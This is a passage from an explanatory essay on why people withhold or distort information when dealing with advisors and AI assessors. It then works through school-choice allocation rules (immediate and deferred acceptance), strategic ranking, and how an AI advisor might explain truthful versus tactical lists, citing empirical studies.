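Many people withhold information even from professionals whose job is to help them. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 American adults in two online samples whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven kinds of information. In one sample, with an average age of 36, 81% had, as had 61% of the other, whose members were 50 or over. Most often, they didn't say that they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation (46% of the younger sample and 31% of the older) or didn't understand instructions (32% and 24%). An advisor needs to hear both, because otherwise it may not notice that its recommendation was wrong or unclear. The samples weren't representative, though, and people were asked about their whole lives, so the figures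 don't show how much a clinician misses at a typical visit.

Conflicting interests explain only part of why people withhold information. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, at 82% in the younger sample and 64% in the older. In about a third of cases, people didn't want the information in their medical record. A chatbot may relieve the fear of a lecture, but a friendly manner doesn't keep information out of the record. People withhold serious matters too. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) found that at least a quarter of those who had experienced depression, suicidality, abuse or sexual assault had hidden it from their clinician.

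Chatbots seem to encourage people to confide some things and discourage them from confiding others, judging by the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues. But its questions were about comfort, and people may type more or less than they say they would.

People also present themselves differently when they think an AI is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, in which people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI assessor than to a human one. In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. If an employer had accepted only scores above 6, 27% of participants would have passed with the AI but not with the human. Some of them would probably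 have answered differently on two occasions even with the same assessor.

The participants acted on what they believed an AI rewards. When Goergen and colleagues had people write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed slightly. Telling people that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

People have less reason to misrepresent themselves to an advisor that doesn't select candidates. But staff may think their employer's career tool is assessing them, even if the employer doesn't intend it to. If they then exaggerate how analytical they are, they would get career advice suited to more analytical people.

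People sometimes distort their answers even when the system's goal matches their own. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. The player chose songs at random, but participants heard different accounts of how it learned their tastes. Those who heard that it gave more weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who heard that it gave more weight to listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't.

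In a survey afterwards, about 47% described similar tactics on the platforms they normally use, though Cen and colleagues relied on ChatGPT to classify the answers. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band. Others avoid clicking "like" on songs they enjoy, so that the system won't fill their feed with similar ones. These people want good recommendations, but they expect the system to give too much weight to a single click. Cen and colleagues are unsure whether the finding extends to decisions with higher stakes. If it does, Mira might play down her interest in music for fear that the advisor will consider nothing else.

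### Arrangements that make honesty worthwhile

In Crawford and Sobel's model, people can tell an advisor more when its interests are closer to theirs, so the most direct remedy is to make the advisor the agent of the person it advises. It would owe its duties to Mira and take no money from anyone with a stake in her choice. Insurers and employers fund their tools because they get something in return. An independent advisor would need public money or fees, and fees would exclude some of the people who need it most. It may also know less than the insurer's own assistant about what a plan covers. And if loyalty to patients leads it to help them exaggerate their pain to the insurer, the insurer will believe all patients less, including the honest ones.

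An organisation that has to both advise people and select among them can separate the two tasks. An employer could store the career tool's answers where recruiters can't open them, and let employees choose which to send on. Employees would then have to enter some things twice, and recruiters would miss suitable people who never applied. An insurer's assistant could explain the options in confidence while a different team decides on coverage from scans and referral letters. A patient with a mild injury can't easily produce a scan of a severe one, so this evidence is harder to fake than the patient's own description. But collecting it burdens people who are already ill, and a scan may not show how much pain someone is in.

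A sceptical employee learns little from a promise to keep advice separate, because an employer that reads the answers has as much reason to promise privacy as one that doesn't. To convince employees, the employer has to make the promise costly to break or possible to check. It could, for example, have an outside company hold the answers under a contract with penalties and pay an auditor to look for leaks. Some employees will still hold back, much as the promise that a human would decide only partly reassured the people in Goergen and colleagues' study.

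Limits on data use can protect people from what might happen to their answers later. A patient who admits to skipping tablets may worry less about the next appointment than about an insurer reading the answer in five years. The developer can delete answers once the decision is made and bar their use for pricing, hiring or advertising. Mira would then have to explain herself again when she next needs advice, and the developer would have less data for improving the system. Testing the advisor for steering would also be harder, because comparing applicants with similar basic values requires a record of those values. The developer could keep answers only from people who agree to it, but that would probably leave out those with the most to hide.

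Finally, the advisor can show people what it has inferred and let them correct it. Mira could mention music freely if she then saw "music matters to you, but less than staying near your friends" and could change it. She might also catch the careless answer about travel that put South above Middle. But checking takes time, and some people will approve a wrong summary without reading it carefully. Others may change their stated wishes to fit a recommendation they have already seen. If the tool also selects people, applicants could keep changing their answers until they got the result they wanted. Such a tool may therefore need to keep the earlier answers and ask why they changed, while an advisor that works only for Mira can let her experiment freely.

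## Working out whether the allocation rule rewards a truthful list

The advisor now knows that Mira wants North most, then Middle, then South. Whether she should submit that order to the school office depends on the allocation rule. Researchers mostly compare two rules, immediate acceptance (also called the Boston mechanism) and deferred acceptance. They differ in whether a school's early acceptances are final.

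### Both rules, round by round

Suppose each school has one place, and Mira competes with two other applicants, Ben and Cleo. Ben has the same preferences as Mira. Cleo wants Middle most, then South, then North. North gives Ben priority over Mira, and Middle gives Mira priority over Cleo. Everyone submits a truthful list.

Under immediate acceptance, each school first considers only the applicants who ranked it first, and its acceptances are final. North takes Ben and rejects Mira, while Middle takes Cleo. In the second round Mira applies to Middle, but it is already full, so her priority over Cleo doesn't help her. In the third round she gets South, which is worth 30 to her. If she had ranked Middle first, she would have beaten Cleo in the first round and got a school worth 80 to her.

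Under deferred acceptance, the first round looks the same, but the schools hold applicants provisionally. In the second round Mira applies to Middle, which compares her with Cleo, holds Mira and rejects Cleo. Cleo then applies to South, which has room, and the places become final. Mira gets Middle although she ranked it second, and she would have got North if Ben hadn't wanted it.

An allocation rule is strategy-proof if no applicant can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Immediate acceptance isn't strategy-proof, since Mira lost 50 by reporting truthfully. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants. Trying for North first doesn't hurt Mira's chances at Middle, because Middle judges her by priority alone, regardless of how high she ranked it.

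This isn't quite obvious, though, because one application can set off a chain of others. Suppose Cleo's second choice is North, North's priority order is Cleo, Mira, Ben, and Middle's is Ben, Mira, Cleo. If Mira starts with North, she pushes out Ben, who pushes Cleo out of Middle, and Cleo then pushes Mira out of North. Ben now blocks her at Middle, so she ends up at South. She may think she should have started with Middle, but she would have ended up at South anyway. She would have pushed out Cleo, Cleo would have pushed Ben out of North, and Ben would have pushed Mira out of Middle. Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-District School Choice*, credit the general proof to Dubins and Freedman in 1981 and Roth in 1982.

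### Mira's best list under each rule

Mira won't usually know what the others have submitted, so the advisor has to work with probabilities. Suppose the office uses immediate acceptance, and Mira has a 0.3 chance of getting North if she ranks it first. If North rejects her, Middle will already be full and she will go to South. A truthful list is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51. If she ranks Middle first, she has a 0.9 chance of getting it and otherwise goes to South. That list is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75, so she should rank Middle first.

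This advice depends on how much she likes Middle. If it were worth less than about 53 to her, she would do better to rank North first. The applicant with the same ranking who values Middle at only 40 would get 39 on average from ranking Middle first, compared with 51 from a truthful list.

Now suppose the office uses deferred acceptance, and Mira has independent chances of 0.3 at North and 0.6 at Middle. Her chance at Middle is lower than before because she also competes there with people North has rejected. The truth is worth

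0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30) = 72,

and ranking Middle first is worth

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30) = 68.4.

The order of the two schools matters only if both would take her, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. In that case, the truthful list gets her North and the other list gets her Middle, a difference of 20 points. Multiplying 20 by 0.18 gives the 3.6-point gap between the two results. Other chances would change the size of the gap, but ranking Middle first would never give a better result.

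The result also holds when the chances are not independent. If the office gives each applicant a single lottery number, a number too low for Middle may also be too low for North. Suppose the top 30% of numbers get into North and the top 60% into Middle. A truthful list is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 66, and a list that ranks Middle first is worth 60.

### List limits, costs and deadlines

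These results assume that Mira can list as many schools as she likes. Suppose the office runs deferred acceptance but allows only one school per list, and sends everyone it can't place to South. Listing North is worth 51 and listing Middle is worth 60, so Mira should leave out her favourite. Real limits are higher, but applicants who would accept more schools than they can list have to make the same kind of decision. Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, class deferred acceptance with limited lists as manipulable, and say that New York City, Ghana and several English districts use it. Once Mira has chosen which schools to include, she should still list them in her true order.

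The effort of applying matters in a similar way. If North requires an audition, Mira has to prepare for it before she knows whether she will get in. Without North on her list, she expects 60 points from Middle and South. Putting North first gains her 40 more if it accepts her, so with a 0.3 chance of acceptance, the audition is worth 12 points of effort. With a 0.1 chance, it is worth only 4, and she might sensibly skip it.

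An early deadline can also make someone give up a first choice. If Middle could promise Mira a place before the office's round on condition that she withdrew from the round, she should accept, because a guaranteed 80 is better than an expected 72. The office would then never learn that she preferred North. Deadlines can fall in the wrong order, too. In Amsterdam in 2024, parents had to submit their lists for ordinary secondary schools by 31 March. According to *De overstap naar het voortgezet onderwijs* (2024), a report by OCO, which advises the city's parents, two special schools announced only in the following week which children they could take. Families who had waited for one of these schools risked having to use the second round, when fewer schools had room.

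### Why job markets offer no such guarantee

Only a procedure that takes in everyone's lists can be strategy-proof. Most job markets have no such procedure, so nobody can promise candidates that they will never lose by being truthful with employers.

New York's high school admissions once worked much like a job market. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, describe the system before the 2004 reform. Students applied to five out of more than 600 programmes, and some got several offers while others got none. They could keep one offer and one place on a waiting list, and the cycle then repeated twice. Three rounds were too few for refused offers to reach everyone who wanted them, a problem economists call congestion, and officials placed most of the remaining students by hand, near their homes.

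Che and colleagues illustrate it with a small model that also applies to employers. Two firms each have one post and can make one offer. Both prefer the stronger of two candidates, and each candidate is equally likely to prefer either firm. Suppose the stronger candidate is worth one and a half times as much as the weaker one. If the firms can't agree on who makes an offer to whom, in equilibrium each makes its offer to the stronger candidate 80% of the time. Both firms then make an offer to the same person 68% of the time, leaving one post empty and one candidate without a job.

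A firm in this position wants to know who will accept, so candidates have reason to sound keen on every firm. Offers also come with different deadlines, so a job advisor needs to ask about the deadlines and the chances of other offers, and revise its advice whenever a new offer arrives.

Having AI agents negotiate for people doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) used such agents to simulate labour markets and high-school and nursery admissions. Central matching rules generally gave more efficient results than free negotiation. They also gave more stable ones, meaning that fewer pairs would have preferred each other to the partners they got.

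### Cambridge

Agarwal and Somaini studied kindergarten admissions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 2004 to 2008. The city had 13 schools and about 400 applicants a year. It used immediate acceptance, and families could list up to three programmes. Children with a sibling at a school had the highest priority there, and every child had priority at the two schools nearest home. Most schools rejected either nobody or everyone who hadn't ranked them first, so a family that ranked a popular school second usually wasted its priority there.

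Agarwal and Somaini used the priority rule to check whether families responded to this. Families just inside and just outside a school's priority boundary live about the same distance from the school, so they should like it about equally. But families just outside were 5.75 percentage points less likely to rank the school first. The gap was 7.3 points at competitive schools. At the others it was about 2 points, which could easily be chance. There was no gap at a boundary where priority didn't change. Neither house prices nor the number of families changed at the priority boundaries, as they might have if families had chosen their homes with the priorities in mind.

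On average, 82% of applicants got the school they had ranked first. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that only 72% got the school they wanted most, because many avoided popular schools. Nobody asked the families which school they wanted most, so the 72% relies on a model in which they know their chances and choose the best list. Even so, it shows how misleading the first figure can be. Boston once used the number of applications to a school as a measure of its performance, and an AI advisor trained on past lists could make the same mistake by inferring that families don't care for the schools they had given up on. It might then steer new applicants away from those schools.

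### Amsterdam

When Agarwal and Somaini wrote, they knew of only two school systems with rules that applicants couldn't manipulate, Boston's and Amsterdam's. Amsterdam had replaced a variant of immediate acceptance with deferred acceptance in 2015. But *Naar een bestendig plaatsingssysteem voor VO scholen in Amsterdam* (van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek, 2020) shows how later improvements made it worthwhile for applicants to be strategic again.

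In 2016 the schools began to honour a pupil's priority at a school only if the pupil ranked that school first. A pupil from a Montessori primary school has priority at the Montessori secondary school but may prefer another popular school. The pupil can safely rank the Montessori school first, but loses that priority by ranking the other school first. This is much the same choice that Mira faces under immediate acceptance.

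The second change was a placement guarantee. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek date it to 2018, while Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues date it to 2019 in *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice* (2025). Pupils who list enough schools (twelve in the more academic tracks) are guaranteed a place at one of them. If the lottery leaves them without one, staff place them by hand, and schools must make up to 4% extra places available for this. Being placed by hand is usually better than getting an eighth or ninth choice, so families can gain by filling the bottom of the list with schools almost certain to reject them. In 2020, oversubscribed schools did appear slightly more often near the bottom of lists. A few schools also lowered their stated capacity so that the extra 4% would bring them back to their normal size.

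Under OSVO's *Procesomschrijving Centrale Loting en Matching*, the school boards' procedure for 2025–26, each pupil still gets a random lottery number. Letting pupils choose in the order of their numbers would be strategy-proof, but the help for unlucky pupils makes the whole procedure manipulable.

Tasnim and colleagues report that as more parents used the trick, the school boards stopped publishing the anonymised preference lists and the lowest lottery number that had won a place at each school, which parents had used to estimate their chances. Parents still shared tactics, and *UvA PhD student*, van den Beukel's (2026) interview with Tasnim, mentions blogs and YouTube videos about them. In the thesis, Tasnim found that the guarantee would fail if 60% of parents used such tactics, because schools can't keep adding places.

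To see whether information encourages manipulation, Tasnim and colleagues asked about 140 Amsterdam parents to choose among three lists for a fictional child. One list was truthful, one replaced the third choice with an oversubscribed school, and an aggressive one replaced both the second and third choices with oversubscribed schools. When parents saw no figures, 80% chose the truthful list. When they saw realistic admission chances, which made the tactical lists look risky and not very useful, 57% chose it. When the researchers raised the aggressive list's chance of the favourite school to 90%, 40% stayed truthful and 39% chose the aggressive list.

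Tasnim and colleagues suggest that clear information about risk could discourage harmful manipulation, but their figures support this only weakly. Showing parents realistic chances reduced aggressive lists from about eight parents to six, but it more than doubled the share who used some tactic. All the parents also saw the scenarios in the same order, so some may have become more willing to use tactics as they went on. The better argument for openness is that tactics rarely work. Tasnim and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which misreporting helped only 1–2% of students, though under a somewhat different rule. In one year, OCO also spoke to dozens of parents whose tactical lists had led to their children being placed at schools they didn't want at all.

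### Keeping two lists

Mira's advisor should therefore ask what she truly wants and work out separately what she should submit. Before drafting the list, it needs to know whether acceptances are final, whether priority depends on how high she ranks a school, how many schools she may list, what happens if none accepts her, and what each application costs. If the rule is strategy-proof and she can list every school she would accept, she should submit her true ranking. Otherwise, the advisor can compare the possible lists as above. Mira's three schools can be ranked in only six ways, but twelve schools can be ranked in about 479 million, so the advisor would then need a shortcut and should say that its list may not be the best one.

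Developers shouldn't rely on a chatbot's unaided answer for this calculation. In simulations by Hoshino and colleagues, agents didn't always report more truthfully under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule in which applicants in effect exchange priorities, than under a modified form of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof. It is safer to look up the rule in the office's documents and have ordinary software do the calculation.

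Under immediate acceptance, Mira would see "What you want: North, Middle, South" and beside it "What we suggest you submit: Middle, North, South". The advisor would explain that Middle will probably be full after the first round. It could add that, if her chance at North is 30%, the suggestion holds as long as her chance at Middle is above 42%. She could correct the first list if the advisor had misunderstood her, or reject the second if she would rather take the risk. If a later round uses a different rule, the advisor can work from the first list again. Where an office withholds the data, as in Amsterdam, the advisor may have no sound basis for a tactic. It should say so and suggest the truthful list, leaving out any school Mira would hate to attend.

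### Whether tactical advice is fair

A tactical list can take a place from someone else. Boston used immediate acceptance until 2005, and a parents' group of about 180 members met to discuss how to use it. The group advised members either to rank first a less popular school that they liked, or to rank a popular school first and a safe one second. Nearly 20% of applicants listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two, and 27% of those applicants got none of the schools they listed. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models such a city with sincere families, who always rank truthfully, and sophisticated families, who choose the best list they can.

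In their model, sincere families in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. A sincere family's child may have the highest priority at the family's second choice and still lose the place to a sophisticated family that ranked the school first. Sophisticated families do at least as well as they would under deferred acceptance, provided they settle on the outcome that suits them best, and they never gain when a sincere family starts ranking schools strategically. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the reform. An AI advisor that sold tactical lists would give its customers the same advantage.

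Later work has found that sincere families don't always lose. Pathak and Sönmez assumed that schools rank every child strictly, but many schools give large groups the same priority and draw lots among them. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large random markets with such priorities, many sincere students prefer immediate acceptance and many sophisticated ones prefer deferred acceptance. In Cambridge, Agarwal and Somaini estimate that about a third of families ranked truthfully even when it wasn't in their interest, and that these families were still better off on average than they would have been under deferred acceptance. Tactical families avoided the popular schools, which left more places there for families who ranked them truthfully. But even if sincere families gain on average, some can still lose their second choice because nobody advised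 them.

Gonczarowski and colleagues add a second district, which uses immediate acceptance and which some families can move to. A sincere family might get nothing there and so take a place in its home district that a sophisticated family wanted. If the sincere family learns to rank schools strategically, it can win a place in the second district, leaving the home place for the sophisticated family. The sophisticated family therefore gains by sharing what it knows, contrary to the earlier result. In large random markets, a constant fraction of sophisticated students are in this position. A sophisticated student may also prefer deferred acceptance for their own district, but Gonczarowski and colleagues concede that this may be rare, and they don't recommend immediate acceptance.

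Some economists defend immediate acceptance because it takes account of how strongly people want a school. Mira gives up on North while the applicant who values Middle at 40 takes the risk, so North's place is more likely to go to someone who would lose a lot without it. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that the average Cambridge student gained from the rule, but only by as much as living 0.08 miles (about 130 metres) closer to school. The gain shrank when they assumed that families misjudged their chances, and became a loss when they assumed that everyone ranked truthfully. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (Ortega, 2026) compares the two rules under truthful lists. In simulations with 10,000 students, the average student got roughly their eighth choice under immediate acceptance and their tenth under deferred acceptance, and Ortega proves that the relative advantage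 vanishes as the market grows. Those students' preferences were random, though, and average rank doesn't measure how much each place matters to the person who gets it.

Free tactical advice for everyone would remove the advantage of belonging to a parents' group, but it wouldn't necessarily make immediate acceptance a good rule. Ortega notes that if all families play their best strategies in the standard model, none does better than it would under deferred acceptance with truthful lists. That result assumes families know one another's preferences. When they don't, and they differ in how strongly they want each school, immediate acceptance can do better.

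Mira's advisor would fail her if it hid a tactic that could raise her expected result from 51 to 75. But its developer can explain the tactic to every applicant for free, and can tell the school office where its rule gives worse results for truthful lists. OCO is more cautious. It explains to any parent how the lottery works, but strongly advises against listing schools the child doesn't want. It also gave 83 information sessions in the 2023–24 school year, mostly in the parts of Amsterdam where most of the poorer families live.

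## Getting people to rank truthfully when truth is the best strategy

If the school office uses deferred acceptance and lets Mira list every school she would accept, her advisor only has to tell her to submit her true order: North, Middle, South. But many applicants in this position submit a different list, including well-educated ones who have repeatedly heard from officials that doing so can't help them.

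### Misreports where truth was safe

Researchers usually can't tell whether a real list is truthful, because they don't know what the applicant wanted. *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, describes an exception in Israel, which has used a version of deferred acceptance since 2014 to admit students to graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes had both funded and unfunded places, and applicants ranked the two separately. The funding carried prestige and came with no conditions, and the universities did not see the lists. Anyone willing to take the unfunded place should therefore have ranked the funded one above it.

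In 2014 and 2015, 704 lists included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones, and 137 of them (19.5%) ranked the funded place lower or left it out. Of these, 73 ranked it lower and 68 left it out, including four that did both. The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, since Hassidim and colleagues couldn't detect applicants who left a favourite programme off their list altogether.

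Every email these applicants received from the matching system told them to submit their true preferences and warned that anything else could only hurt them. A pop-up alert also appeared whenever someone ranked only some of a programme's places, so the people who left out the funded place had been warned. Slips with the mouse don't seem a likely explanation, because applicants found the website easy to use and nobody complained of having entered the wrong order.

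Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, avoided the problem of unknown preferences by assigning preferences to the participants. They recruited 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings to the national match for hospital posts, which uses a version of deferred acceptance. The students then ranked five fictional hospitals under the same rule. A place at the best hospital paid a $50 gift card, the worst paid $7.50, and everyone had some chance at every hospital. Even so, 23.3% put the hospitals in the wrong order or left some out. Misreporting was more common among students who said they had also misreported in the real match (33.0%, against 22.6% of the others), which suggests that the exercise partly reflects how students behave when their careers depend on it.

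### What the errors cost

Few of the Israeli errors changed who got a scholarship. When Hassidim and colleagues reran the match with each funded place moved to just above the unfunded one, three of 130 applicants gained a scholarship. When they moved the funded place to the top of the list instead, ten did. The smallest scholarships were worth about $2,000 a year.

Shorrer and Sóvágó looked for similar errors in Hungarian college admissions, where applicants passed up financial aid. They estimated that 12–19% of the errors were costly, with an average cost of $3,000 to $3,500, according to *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022). *Leveraging Uncertainties to Infer Preferences* (Che, Hahm and He, 2023) cites earlier work showing that 35% of college applicants in the Australian state of Victoria failed to list cheaper options correctly,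 but that only 1–20% of these mistakes had consequences.

Most errors are harmless because they involve places the applicant couldn't have got anyway. With the previous section's chances of 0.3 at North and 0.6 at Middle, Mira would lose an average of 12 points by leaving North out and 3.6 by ranking it second. If her chance at North were only 1%, those losses would fall to 0.4 and 0.12 points.

So a lot depends on whether she has judged her chances correctly. Che and colleagues point out that a lottery can give applicants a chance at a school they would otherwise have had no hope of entering, and they can then lose out by neglecting it. In the medical students' exercise, where everyone had a chance at every hospital, those who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. Some of that gap arose because students with low scores both earned less and misreported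 more.

Harmless errors can still mislead anyone who learns from the lists, including the developer of an AI advisor, just as the tactical lists in Cambridge can. Che and colleagues studied high-school admissions on Staten Island in New York, where Black and Hispanic students attend programmes with a much higher share of Black and Hispanic pupils than other students do. Their preferred model predicts that abolishing all the schools' priorities would narrow this gap by two percentage points. A model that assumes every list is truthful predicts only half that reduction, because it counts students who left out a school they couldn't get into as not wanting to go there.

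### Why people misreport

The simplest explanation is that people don't realise the truth is safe. Mira might end up at South if she submits her true order, and she might get Middle if she puts it first, so the truthful list looks riskier. To see that it isn't, she has to notice that whenever the second list would get her Middle, the truthful one would get her either Middle or North. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof if people can see that truth is best without this case-by-case comparison, because the worst result of being truthful is at least as good as the best result of misreporting. Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that no rule that always respects both sides' rankings, as deferred acceptance does, can meet this standard in general.

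Their results partly fit this explanation. Medical students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more often truthful. Those who expected to get their first choice in the real match were less often truthful in the exercise (75% compared with 80%). Perhaps they believed in putting hospitals they were likely to get first, and had done so in their real lists.

But people can understand the procedure and still misreport. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 324 parents and 216 students each ranked seven fictional schools once, and earned £55 if they got a place at their favourite. Under deferred acceptance, only 26% of parents and 22% of students were truthful, though 88% of participants had passed quizzes on the rules. Participants with higher reasoning scores were less truthful, the opposite of the pattern among the medical students.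 The parents rarely made the crudest error, ranking another school above a favourite that was certain to admit them. Freer and colleagues infer that parents' misreports were more deliberate than students'. Truth-telling rates under deferred acceptance ranged from 16% to over 90% in earlier experiments, so the 26% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for parents in general.

Distrust of the authorities seems to explain little of the untruthful ranking. Among the medical students, 97.3% trusted the national match to run its procedure honestly. While 63% doubted that their fellow students would rank truthfully, those who did were no less truthful than the others. In Israel, only three of the applicants whom Hassidim and colleagues surveyed blamed their errors on misunderstanding or mistrusting the system. The most common reasons applicants gave were that their chances were slim and that they were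 trying to improve them.

There is good evidence that low chances lead people to misreport their preferences. Israeli applicants whom no programme found acceptable were about twice as likely as others to misrank the funded places. Weak applicants may differ from strong ones in other ways, but Rees-Jones and Skowronek assigned scores at random in their exercise, and 29% of students near the bottom still misreported, compared with 14% near the top. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which people picked prizes in order of a random priority score. Participants with the lowest score misreported about 37 percentage points more often than those with the highest.

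People with low chances may take less care because their errors do less harm. Meisner and von Wangenheim suggest that they may also be protecting themselves from disappointment. Suppose Mira is certain of a place at Middle if she wants it, and has a chance *p* at North. Trying for North first raises her expected value from 80 to 80 + 20*p*. But in their model she also compares the school she gets with the one she might have got, and feels a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If Λ is the difference between the weights she gives to losses and gains, these comparisons reduce her expected value by 20Λ*p*(1 − *p*). She should therefore try for North only if Λ(1 − *p*) is below 1. If Λ is 1.25, she would do better to give up on North whenever her chance there is under 20%.

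Unlike simple confusion, this model predicts that a loss-averse applicant who ranks their third choice first will also rank their second choice above their favourite. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that such lists are common in the laboratory data they examined. But when Rees-Jones and Skowronek reminded a random half of their students which hospital they expected to get, to make any disappointment more vivid, the reminder made no difference. Meisner and von Wangenheim regard loss aversion as only part of the explanation, since some people respond to advice and training.

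The distinction matters to an advisor. If Mira leaves North out because she thinks a rejection there would hurt her chances at Middle, she has made a mistake and would want to know. If she leaves it out to avoid spending the spring hoping to get in, she may fully understand the rule, and the truthful list isn't necessarily best for someone with her feelings.

### Whose advice helps

People often ask friends who have been through the process for advice. Zhu (2015), in *Experience Transmission*, tested such advice by having participants play a matching game under deferred acceptance 15 times and then write advice for successors with the same preferences, whose earnings they would share. When people had different favourites, 81% of the advisers recommended ranking truthfully, and newcomers who read their advice became significantly more truthful. When people competed for the same favourites,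 69% recommended it, and the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Zhu showed other newcomers a record of earlier choices and payoffs instead of advice. The record helped when favourites differed but did harm when people competed for the same ones, perhaps because some misreports had earned as much as truthful rankings.

Few families apply to secondary schools 15 times. Ding and Schotter ran a version in which each generation played once and then advised the next, and Zhu reports that truth-telling declined over the generations. That setup is closer to how parents advise one another. It is probably also closer to a chatbot's training data, if what it learned about school choice came from forums where people describe the one time they applied.

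Among the medical students, those who had used the national match's own website were 12 percentage points more likely to be truthful, or 10 points after Rees-Jones and Skowronek adjusted for other differences. Advice from fellow students made no difference after the same adjustment. Students who look up official guidance may already be more careful, so the website may not have caused the whole gap. When students wrote down the advice they had heard, a substantial share of the recommended strategies, from every type of source, were misguided. Rees-Jones and Skowronek cite experiments by Guillén and Hing and by Guillén and Hakimov as evidence that advice can sway people considerably when a rule is hard to understand, which also makes bad advice more dangerous.

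Official advice clearly isn't enough, or the Israeli emails telling applicants what to do would have worked better. In the 2014 survey, 18% thought there was an advantage in ranking programmes where they had better chances, even though the question included a reminder that there wasn't. Another 21% thought there was no advantage but couldn't explain why.

### Describing the rule so that the reason is visible

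An advisor could explain the rule by going through the rounds of applications and rejections, as the previous section did. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, found that this teaches people how the rounds work but little about whether ranking truthfully is safe. They gave 542 people one of five descriptions, had them play ten rounds of a game for money, and then tested whether they understood that ranking truthfully was safe. After the usual step-by-step description, 76% could work out an allocation without error at the first attempt. But this group averaged only 56% on the test about truthful ranking, close to the 54% averaged by people who had learned almost nothing about the rule.

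The best results came from a description that leaves out the rounds. In it, other people's rankings determine a "menu" of prizes you could obtain, and you receive whichever of these you ranked highest. Since your own ranking can't change the menu, you can only lose by ranking a worse prize above a better one. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) develops the theory behind such descriptions. People who read the menu description averaged 71%, compared with 62% for a plain-language version of the textbook definition. When Gonczarowski and colleagues added a full account of how the procedure works out the menu, the average fell to 58%.

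Mira's case shows why a menu makes the argument easier. With a 0.3 chance at North, a 0.6 chance at Middle and South as a fallback, she has four possible menus:

| Schools that would take her | Chance | True order gets her | Middle first gets her | Leaving North out gets her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, Middle, South | 0.18 | North | Middle | Middle |
| North, South | 0.12 | North | North | South |
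| Middle, South | 0.42 | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| South | 0.28 | South | South | South |
| Average value to her | | 72 | 68.4 | 60 |

The true order is no worse in any row. Mira doesn't need the probabilities to see this, so she can rely on it even if the advisor has estimated her chances badly.

Better understanding changed behaviour only modestly. People ranked the prizes in their true order 59% of the time after the menu description and 48% after the nearly empty one. Below a score of about 75–80% on the test, people ranked truthfully around half the time, whatever their score. Above it, the rate was mostly 80–100%. Answers to practical questions, such as whether one might sometimes have to rank the best prize second, predicted behaviour far better than answers to abstract ones. High scorers may differ from others in ways that no description can produce, so raising Mira's score might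 not make her as likely to rank truthfully as they are.

### A rule that isn't strategy-proof but may draw more truth

School offices could also change the rule. Deferred acceptance sometimes gives students worse places than necessary because it respects priorities that don't help the people who hold them. In the chain of applications described in the previous section, Mira pushes Ben out of North, which leads to further rejections and eventually her own. She ends up at South, with Cleo at North and Ben at Middle, although Ben would rather have North and Cleo would rather have Middle. If Mira gave up her priority at North and Middle, Ben and Cleo would each get their first choice, and she would still be at South. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, the office asks students to waive such priorities. This rule isn't strategy-proof, because some students can occasionally gain by misreporting.

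Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024), in *School Choice with Consent*, nevertheless found that people were more truthful under this rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance. Freer and colleagues report rates of 67% and 44%. The difference appeared whether or not anyone could gain by misreporting. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that the adjusted rule may be so complicated that people give up looking for a tactic and just tell the truth. The students who benefited most from the rule were more truthful, and truth-telling fell when the waiver became compulsory.

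Freer and colleagues didn't find the same effect in parents. 29% ranked truthfully under the adjusted rule and 26% under the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cerrone and colleagues' participants played 20 rounds with full information about everyone's preferences, while the parents ranked schools once and knew much less, as they would in a real application. The parents' result is therefore the better guide for a school office, though one experiment with parents isn't conclusive.

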